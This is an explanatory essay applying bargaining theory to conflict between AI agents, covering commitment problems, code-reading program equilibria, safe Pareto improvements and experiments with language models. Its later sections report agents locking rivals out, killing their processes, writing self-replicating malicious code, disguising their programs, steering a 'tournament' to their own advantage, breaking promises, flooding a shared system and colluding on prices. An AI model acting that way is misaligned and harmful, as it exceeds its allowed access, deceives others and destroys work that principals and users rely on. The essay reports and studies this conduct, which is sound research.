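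If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages about $16.70 per pair, which is as much as the trades are worth. Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes only those trades in which the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. It misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

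The theorem's conclusion need not hold if its conditions are not met. Suppose the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either $0 or $3 to the buyer. A fixed price of $2 then leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Similarly, the theorem does not rule out peace between rivals who both know that a fight would be costly, because they know that some settlement would be better for both. Fearon takes this as a sign that private information does more harm when the bargaining range is narrow.

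### Promises that the stronger side won't keep

Two agents that know everything about each other may still fight if one is about to become stronger. Suppose agents A and B compete for a prize of 100 credits in each of two periods. A would win a fight 70% of the time now, but only 30% later. A fight now costs each side 10 credits, and the winner takes both prizes. A can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 credits from fighting now, and B can expect 50.

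If they stay at peace, the most B can give A now is the whole first prize of 100 credits. In the second period, B will offer A no more than 20 credits, because that is all A could expect from a fight (0.3 × 100 − 10). Peace is therefore worth at most 120 credits to A, which is less than the 130 it expects from attacking now, so A attacks. Both would have preferred any division of the 200 credits that gave A between 130 and 150. B would willingly promise A 35 credits from the second prize, but A knows that once B is strong, it will have no reason to hand over more than 20.

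The example assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising side makes the later demand. If A made it instead, A could hold out for 40 credits in the second period, and peace would be worth up to 140 to A. Under Powell's stricter condition, fighting is unavoidable whoever makes the offers if the rising side's payoff from fighting increases by more than the fight would destroy. Here that would require A's chance of winning to fall below 20%. Between 20% and 40%, the outcome depends on who can make the final demand. Above 40%, B can always offer enough to keep the peace.

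As Fearon explains, the declining side, A, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. B, the rising side, may therefore want to limit its own growth. It would gain from a reliable way to stay weak enough that A's later chances of winning never fell below 40%.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation does not say how fighting solves the problem that the promise could not. The example assumed that one fight would decide both prizes, but if B's principal can restart its agent the next day, a victory may settle only the first. Fighting now would then be worth 60 credits to A, plus the 20 it could still get in the second period, for a total of 80. A would do better to accept the first prize without fighting.

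Some prizes are a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would rather have avoided. AI agents might fight over computing power or access to a network for the same reason. Fearon's analysis suggests that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the odds of winning. Agents can hand over computing power an hour at a time, so each side can check that the other is keeping to the deal, but they can't hand over an administrator's password in such small steps.

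An advantage for whoever attacks first can also make peace unstable. In the example with a single prize of 100 credits, A might win 75% of the time if it struck first but only 45% if B did. A would then hold back only if a settlement gave it at least 65 credits, and B only if it got at least 45. Together they need 110, so no settlement can last without outside enforcement. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

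Drawing lots for a prize that cannot be divided raises the same problem of trust. If the prize is worth 100 credits and A has a 60% chance in the draw, A and B can expect 60 and 40 credits, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. But if A loses the draw, it can either accept nothing or start a fight from which it can expect 50 credits.

Finally, defending an agreement year after year may use up more resources than fighting would. Powell notes that most models of war leave out the expense of staying armed. When models include it, a state may prefer to attack if deterring its rival indefinitely would be expensive enough.

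The cause of a fight may affect how long it lasts. A fight that begins because the sides misjudged each other should become easier to settle as they learn. Powell cites Fearon's observation that the two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. AI agents may learn about each other in minutes. That could shorten fights caused by misjudgment, but not fights that continue because the sides can't trust each other to keep a settlement.

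### Demands that clash

Agents can also fight because each expects the other to give way. In the first example, where a settlement could give A anything from 50 to 70 credits, suppose both sides know the odds and costs. Each side can be flexible or insist on a fixed amount, which is 65 credits for A and 45 for B. If both are flexible, they agree on 60 for A and 40 for B. If only one insists, it gets what it asked for. If both insist, their demands add up to 110 and they fight, which leaves A with 50 and B with 30 on average.

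Insisting gains an agent 5 credits if the other is flexible and costs it 5 if the other insists. Each will therefore insist if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be flexible, and when both think so, they fight. They already know each other's strength and are wrong only about each other's strategy, so better information about strength would not prevent the fight. Being able to make binding promises may not help either, and can make matters worse if each agent hurries to bind itself before the other does.

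### Is the list complete?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that these causes account for nearly every case in which rational agents reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative. They call an agent rational if it maximises its expected payoff. Their argument is informal and works by elimination.

A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues applies to agents that have no private information. If these agents can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, the theorem guarantees that any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be reached in equilibrium, meaning that no agent has a reason to change its own strategy. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to make such promises, or unable to draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. Private information is another possible cause of waste,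 but only if the agents cannot or will not reveal it.

This leaves situations in which a good equilibrium exists but the agents don't reach it. They may be stuck in a worse one, like two hunters who each chase hares because neither trusts the other to help catch a stag. They may also misjudge each other's strategies, as in the example of clashing demands. Finally, an agent may refuse to cooperate because it thinks its rival might punish cooperation. Clifton and colleagues consider this implausible, but rationality alone does not rule it out.

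The list leaves out ordinary errors. An AI agent that misreads an offer or misunderstands its instructions can start a fight that none of these causes explains.

### Agents that don't mind the damage

The list also leaves out spiteful and unforgiving agents, which do not count all of the damage as a loss. Even mild spite makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous, because it narrows the bargaining range. Suppose A and B each count a credit lost by the other as half a credit gained. In the first example, the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting then shrinks from 50–70 credits for A to about 57–63. If each valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, the range would disappear.

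Training on relative performance could favour spite. For example, agents might play in pairs, with the higher scorer surviving. If a move lowers an agent's own score by 5 points and its opponent's by 8, it destroys 13 points in total but improves the agent's relative position by 3, so agents that use it are more likely to survive.

In a pool of 100 agents, taking 8 points from a single rival lowers the average score of the other 99 by only 0.08, which does not justify giving up 5 points to do it. In a large pool, the move helps only if it harms most of the rivals at once, for example by crashing a market they all use. Training that pits agents against one opponent or a few should therefore create the strongest pressure towards spite.

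Clifton and colleagues draw on evolutionary models in which natural selection favours spite, and suggest that AI training could create similar pressures. They also mention a less direct route, in which an AI system that infers its goals from human behaviour may copy biases that make people quarrelsome, including some that those people would not endorse on reflection.

### Which causes are likelier between AI agents?

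The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's framework to a possible war between humanity and AI systems of comparable power. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's benchmark scores into a chance of victory. The two sides would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. People and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

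Capabilities are also hard to measure when AI agents face each other. A firm can look up how its rival's model performs on public tests, but it cannot see the instructions, tools and budget the rival has given its agent, and these may decide the outcome. Some of Goldstein's other points apply less well. Two agents built on the same model will probably interpret evidence in similar ways, so they should disagree mainly when one has evidence the other lacks. Agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day will also soon have the track record that humans and AI systems would lack before a first war.

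Goldstein's second concern is that AI systems may gain power quickly. They improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI that helps to build better AI could speed this up. Humanity might attack before it fell too far behind, or AI systems might expect this and attack first. The two sides could also struggle to compromise on whether humans may switch the systems off or whether the systems may improve themselves, because any concession would change the balance of power. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which suggests that rational rivals can bargain through gradual shifts in power, so sudden shifts are the most dangerous.

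Sudden shifts in power could be common between AI agents, since a principal can replace its agent with a much stronger model overnight. But only relative strength matters, so if both principals can buy the new model on the same day, each side's odds of winning hardly change. The risk is greatest when one side will have exclusive access to a better model and the other side knows it. Agents that can revise their agreement every minute can handle gradual changes, because the shift between revisions is never large, but their speed doesn't help with a sudden jump.

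In ordinary commerce, private information and clashing demands are probably more likely causes of conflict than broken promises. A court can make B's principal pay the 35 credits it promised, but it cannot tell A the lowest price B would accept. Legal enforcement still has gaps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a principal may commit itself to fair dealing while its agent develops a different strategy during the negotiation. Broken promises are a more serious danger where courts have little power, as with anonymous agents, cross-border cyberattacks, or AI systems that control resources without answering to any principal.

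How much a fight destroys also depends on whether the two sides can keep it limited. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, have often helped human enemies keep wars limited. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems would have too little in common to find such boundaries, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect. Two AI agents are more alike, so each could threaten to answer an attack in kind. But they would still need a boundary that both recognised, and boundaries that protect people, such as a rule against disabling hospital networks,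 might not matter to the agents unless their principals insisted on them.

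## Could AI agents settle where people would fight?

Rivals may fight because they cannot prove how strong they are, bind themselves to a deal or foresee that their demands will clash. People have trouble with all three because an opponent cannot read their minds. An AI agent is software, so a rival could in principle copy, inspect and test it. If these methods worked well enough, capable agents could settle nearly every dispute by dividing what is at stake according to each side's chance of winning a fight.

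### Merging and die rolls

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, has proposed that two AIs could rewrite their goals into a compromise that each can check, or jointly build a successor with the compromise goals and give it all their resources. Suppose A and B dispute 100 credits and A would win a fight 60% of the time. Their successor could give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If payoffs are logarithmic, so that each further credit matters less, the successor does best by spending 60 credits on A's goals and 40 on B's. If every credit mattered equally, it would spend all 100 on A's goals, so B would have to insist on a fixed share.

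Royal families sometimes tried something similar through marriage, but children do not reliably inherit their parents' aims. Dai also points to large companies, which achieve much less than they could because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop shirking, monitoring and infighting. Merged AIs would have no separate interests to fight over.

A simpler example comes from the discussion of Dai's proposal. Countries A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over unless it shows a ten. B's chances would be no worse than in a war, and together the countries would save $2 trillion.

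But A can still attack if it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of being taken over to 99%. B could surrender in return for compensation, but A can seize the compensation once it is in control.

Some disputes can be settled by a random draw without anyone to enforce the result. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe two firms whose negotiating agents must use the same format, either ordinary language or structured messages. One format gives the first firm 5 and the second 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and each firm loses 2 if the formats differ. In one equilibrium, the firms choose at random and their combined payoff averages only about 1.8. If a mediator instead tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, their combined payoff is 8. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation, because the formats would then differ. By contrast, a country that loses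 a die roll may gain by fighting rather than accepting the result.

Merging avoids this problem if the handover is complete, because neither side keeps the means to break the deal. However, an AI could still cheat by secretly keeping some resources or a copy of itself, and software is easy to copy and hide.

### Promises written in code

Agents could also keep their separate goals and make their promises readable. Suppose A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows A's payoff first.

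| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a one-sided promise doesn't help. If agent A binds itself to cooperate, agent B can defect and get 5.

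In 2004 Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each side submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain how this can produce cooperation with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

1. A and B both submit CliqueBot.
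2. Each program compares the other's code with its own, finds that they match and cooperates. Each side gets 3.
3. If B submits a different program instead, A's program finds no match and defects.
4. B then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true of A.

Two programs form a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by replacing its own. Two copies of CliqueBot form a fragile one, because CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a sturdier program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its move.

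If both sides submit this program, A's program simulates B's, which may simulate A's, and so on. Each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program always cooperates and every earlier program copies it, so both sides cooperate. If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates only 5% of the time. B then averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

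Other programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Duclaux and colleagues recount earlier work showing that two such programs find the proof and cooperate when they meet, provided that the search allows long enough proofs. This holds even though the reasoning seems circular, since each must prove something about a program that is searching for the same proof. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the proof-based and simulating programs also cooperate with each other, so rivals don't have to agree on one design beforehand.

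The theorem by Kalai and colleagues about promises that depend on each other extends this to other games, even if agents can choose not to commit. In the dispute where A expects 50 credits from a fight and B expects 30, such promises could support any split that gives A between 50 and 70. But the theorem doesn't specify which split the agents should choose.

### Showing strength without giving away secrets

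Readable promises can also help an agent prove its strength. Clifton and colleagues describe an agent whose strength depends on a secret technology. It could reveal the secret if its rival first commits not to exploit the secret and to settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds of winning as a war. Alternatively, the agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that an efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can make such conditional disclosures and commitments.

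In the earlier example of private information, A did not know whether B was weak or strong. A offered 20 credits, and half the time this led to a fight that destroyed 20. If B could prove its strength, A would offer a weak B 20 credits and a strong B 60. They would never fight, and A would keep 60 credits on average instead of 50. B would gain nothing unless A shared the saving, so A might have to offer a little more to persuade B to reveal its strength.

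### Making a clash harmless

When agents fight because each expects the other to give way, proof of strength does not help them. The table shows the earlier example of clashing demands, with A's credits listed first.

| | B is flexible | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A insists | 65, 35 | Fight: 50, 30 |

If A and B are each sure that the other will be flexible, A expects to get 65 credits and B expects 45. These add up to 110, so no fixed split of the 100 credits will satisfy both.

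In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way round this, called a safe Pareto improvement. In this example, the principals let their agents bargain as before, but if both agents insist, they split the prize 60/40 instead of fighting. When deciding whether to insist, however, the agents must still value this split as if it were the fight, at only 50 for A and 30 for B.

The agents then insist as often as before. If each insists half the time, they clash in a quarter of disputes. Each clash used to destroy 20 credits, an average loss of 5 per dispute, and now destroys none. All other outcomes stay the same, so neither principal can lose from the change, whatever it expected the other side to do.

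The agents must keep treating a clash as damaging. If they acted on its real value, both would always insist, and every dispute would end in a 60/40 split. A principal that expected to get more than that would refuse to take part.

The method therefore assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Each principal must also be able to bind its agent to the new rule and check that the other principal has done the same. And the agents must act on preferences that differ from their principals', as *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes about Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework.

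Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this last requirement by changing the real payoffs. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Both get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but the second player never would, because swerving always gives it more.

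The players agree to choose between tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and commit to actions and payments that depend on which tokens they choose. This agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. Since all the payoffs change by the same formula, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no outcome is worse for anyone. If only the first player dares, for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both dare, they hold a lottery that leads to the −9 outcome only five times in twelve.

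Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if players can sell outsiders a contract whose payout depends on the tokens, a safe improvement exists for almost any game in which the total payoff can vary. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar safeguard into programs that read each other's code. The programs work out what their default strategies would lead to, and if the result would be wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

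A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If she carried out the threat, Bob would be unharmed. The adverts would have used up people's work, but burning banknotes destroys little of real value. Burning them mainly makes everyone else's money worth very slightly more, so most of Alice's $100 is transferred to other people.

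In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared four methods on models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Further training on examples worked best, closely followed by a method with three separate prompts. These have the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation alone.

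The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. However, the experiment did not include a real opponent, and Alice would switch to the harmless threat only if she believed Bob's agent cared about it.

### When code is hard to read

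CliqueBot is short enough to check line by line, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and a reader cannot tell from them what the model plans to do. It may also lack explicit goals that a merger could combine. Dai replies that AIs could merge without writing their goals down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode the goals and building a successor that follows a weighted average of them. If some designs' goals could not be isolated, designs with separable goals could outcompete them by merging. This assumes that separable designs would be nearly as capable in other ways.

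Even a limited ability to inspect each other could help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas in which programs had only partial information about their opponents, much as an agent might know only that its rival uses a model from the same family. More transparency led to more cooperation.

Each agent could also leave its decision to a short program that the other can read. But *Conditional Recall* warns that such schemes can fail if the other side can't inspect all the code or if someone can change it afterwards. A neutral platform could prevent these problems by running both programs, but the agents would then depend on an outside enforcer, as people depend on courts.

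### When promises and threats make things worse

If agents can make binding promises, each has a reason to commit first. In the example of clashing demands, if A visibly commits to insisting before B has chosen, B does best to be flexible, and A gets 65 credits. B has the same incentive, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they fight. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Fast agents might commit before thinking through the consequences, and stronger commitments are harder to undo.

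Clifton and colleagues accept that better promises and disclosure do not solve this problem. They suggest that agents add a fallback to their commitments, so that if their demands clash, they bargain again, with a further fallback if that round fails too. Safe Pareto improvements are another kind of fallback. An agent can adopt one without weakening its bargaining position, but both sides need to have it in place before they clash.

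Making threats more credible can also increase losses. Suppose A demands 20 credits from B and threatens an attack that would cost B 40 credits and A 10. If nobody believes the threat, A has no reason to make it. But suppose A can commit itself to attacking any target that refuses, and four out of five targets pay. A then gains an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 credits per threat, so it has reason to threaten everyone it can. The average threat transfers 0.8 × 20 = 16 credits and destroys 0.2 × (40 + 10) = 10.

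If every target paid, only the transfer would remain. Clifton and colleagues therefore warn that partial improvements in credibility might increase losses even if perfect credibility would remove some causes of conflict. Similarly, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research showing that the ability to simulate other agents can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make new threats possible. Surrogate goals would limit the damage. If A threatened to burn 10 credits instead of attacking, the average loss per threat would fall from 10 credits to at most 2.

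Clifton and colleagues expect that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An AI that took the time to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Even later, AIs may struggle to verify how hard a complex opponent would fight if the only way to find out is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

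Clifton and colleagues propose teaching early systems to reason cautiously about commitments, so that they don't lock themselves into disastrous ones. In the meantime, agents can use human institutions that don't require them to understand each other. An escrow service, for example, can hold a deposit without knowing anything about the agent that paid it.

### Tests with language models

Language models often break promises when nothing enforces them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often groups of a single model broke their stated commitments in various ten-round games. In the diner's dilemma, a GPT model broke 97% of them, a Llama model 98% and a Claude model 27%. In a tragedy of the commons, the figures were 74%, 10% and 54%. A model that usually keeps its commitments in one setting may therefore often break them in another.

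In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether contracts help AI agents cooperate. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one needed the other's help. A player that reached the goal earned 20 points plus 5 for every chip it had left. The players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but they broke an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

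Across six models and 80 boards, the players earned 77% of the maximum joint score without contracts and 89% when they could negotiate a contract that software then enforced. Contracts written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model sometimes made results worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without contracts, 79% with software-enforced contracts and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Wyse and colleagues found that players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed.

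On boards where one player could reach the goal without help, software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's, so the gain was not a transfer from the stronger player. Most of these results come from a single game per board and contract type, and each model played only against copies of itself.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did mix different models. It compared ways of encouraging cooperation in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made more than 50,000 decisions. Two of the methods were mediators, which act for every player that delegates its decision, and contracts, which set payments between players that depend on what they do. For both, the models proposed designs and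 voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their and their past partners' actions | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their own actions only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
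| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others. The models achieved at least 99% of the possible gain under each of repeated play, mediators and contracts, but their share fell to 2% without any arrangement. Competition between agents could therefore spread or discourage cooperation, depending on whether good institutions exist.

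Contracts also moved some of the gains from one participant to another. Every model would have earned more if everyone had cooperated than if everyone had defected. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% of that gain, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. The experiment also made enforcement easy, because the payoffs were public and the software carried out every payment at no cost. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open networks often have no central authority that could enforce payments.

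Programs that read each other's code have produced less consistent results. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read the code for 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate with a cooperative partner in all ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

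They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponent's code, with instructions to maximise each program's payoff, to do so without exploiting others, or to use deception where that helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much better. In a simulation where successful types spread, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoffs displaced both other types. Being able to read all of an opponent's code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, even with only two players.

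## What do AI agents do when their instructions clash?

In most of the games researchers have used to test language models, each player knows that it has an opponent and what every outcome is worth. An AI agent at work may know neither, and may not discover that another agent has a conflicting task until its own work starts to disappear. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes what happened when it deliberately set up such a clash.

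### Three agents and one program

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and all three could work on a fourth machine that held the server side of an application written in the programming language Python. One copy was told to rewrite the application in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

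Agents from every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and wrote malicious code that copied itself. They also disguised their own programs as a rival's work or as routine maintenance. One agent running on the model Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but thought the alternative might be an endless fight that left the server unusable.

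Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the agents were still in conflict after four hours.

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software for checking AI-written code, reports that 61% of the 120 Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of the 120 Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. With Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, most runs settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies alongside the code, removed their malicious programs, explained how the clash arose and asked for a human to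 step in.

The 98% includes some runs in which one agent locked the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic found that the Mythos models were often quick to win by force before making peace, and concluded that a model's skill at its work does not make it better at coordinating. The skills that help an agent finish a rewrite also help it shut out a rival.

The three Claude agents started these fights before they knew there was anything to negotiate, whereas the rivals in Fearon's bargaining theory know what they are fighting over but cannot see each other's strength or trust each other's promises. The agents mistook a conflicting instruction for hostility, and those that reached a truce did so after recognising that the others were also following orders. They could have found this out earlier with almost no effort, since any of them could have left a note on the shared machine.

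### What the sabotage cost

The three instructions conflicted because the server could run only one version of the application, so at least two had to fail however well the agents behaved. The sabotage added a separate loss because it destroyed work and could take the server out of use.

Invented figures help to separate destroyed value from transferred value. Suppose each principal gains 100 credits if the server runs its preferred language and nothing otherwise. A rewrite uses 10 credits of computing. In a long fight, each agent spends another 15 credits on sabotage, and users of the application lose 20 credits because it keeps failing.

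| What happens | Winning principal | Each losing principal | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents draw lots first, and only the winner starts work | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All three finish, then choose one version | 90 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| One agent spends 5 credits on locking out the others when they are half finished | 85 | −5 | 0 | 75 |
| One agent wins after a long fight | 75 | −25 | −20 | 5 |
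| A long fight has no winner | none | −25 | −20 | −95 |

If Go wins the draw instead of Rust, 90 credits go to a different principal and the total stays the same. Compared with the draw, a long fight with a winner destroys 85 credits, and one without a winner destroys 185.

The third row shows that an early lockout can waste less than a friendly agreement reached after everyone has finished, so how a conflict ends is a poor measure of how much it wasted. Anthropic reported how and when the runs ended, but not how much work the agents destroyed or how long the server was unusable. The Mythos 5 runs probably destroyed less work than those in which older models fought for the full four hours, because most of them were shorter, but the truce rate alone would not show this.

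Passivity keeps the group's total losses low, but the principal whose agent refused to give way gets the whole prize. If principals noticed this, each would have a reason to choose a more stubborn agent, and a group of stubborn agents would produce the outcomes in the last two rows of the table.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, objects that a truce can succeed while two of the three users lose what they asked for. Any single choice of language would have had that result, but the agents could not know whether they had to choose only one. Software is easy to copy, so a person who heard about the clash might have given each user a separate server. If all three versions were useful, that would have been worth 300 credits, minus 30 for the rewrites and the price of two more servers, which is far more than the best row in the table. This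 remained possible only when the agents asked for human help instead of settling the matter among themselves.

### A tournament that the losers accepted

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, so the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the code and gave up the tasks their users had set.

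Surprisingly, the losers conceded. Like the country that loses a die roll, they could have kept fighting, since nothing outside the agreement bound them to it.

The tournament was less neutral than it looked. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent had concluded that Rust would probably win a performance test. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or choosing whichever measure favoured its own side. A different test, such as how easily the users' staff could maintain the code, might have favoured another language.

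The choice of test moves value between principals without destroying any. If the prize is 100 credits, a fair draw is worth about 33 to each of the three principals. A performance test that gives Rust a 90% chance and the others 5% each is worth 90 credits to Rust's principal and 5 to each of the others. Those two could expect more from a fight, since three equal rivals in Tullock's contest each spend about 22 credits and come out about 11 ahead on average. The Go and TypeScript agents would have rejected the test if they had understood the odds and cared only about winning. They may have misjudged their chances, or cared about ending the conflict fairly as well as finishing their tasks.

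Part of Rust's advantage may also have been a real gain. If all three principals wanted a fast application, a speed test would help find the version worth most to them together. But no principal had told the agents how much speed mattered compared with the choice of language, so the agents were trading things away without knowing their value.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can also waste a great deal without attacking each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

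If places go to agents roughly in proportion to the requests they send, this is Tullock's lottery with requests as tickets. If every agent had sent a thousandth as many, each would have had about the same chance of getting its jobs accepted, and the system would have had 2,400 requests to deal with. When one agent gets a place instead of another, that is a transfer. The work of answering the extra requests is a loss. The agents hardly notice it, because sending a request takes almost no effort and the shared system has to answer it. The loss would be larger if answering requests left the system less capacity to run jobs. Anthropic does not say how many jobs it could have accepted without the extra requests.

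As one remedy, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends building limits into the system, including a request quota and a minimum wait between attempts. A quota seems more reliable because it works even if the agents break their agreements. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. This can also prevent conflict between them, as when the company's agents fixed prices in a simulated market instead of undercutting each other.

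### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports 21 simulated crises in which language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led two fictional nuclear powers. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Each turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which it was free to ignore.

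A single territory score, zero-sum by design, decided who won. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright once it was 5 points ahead. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

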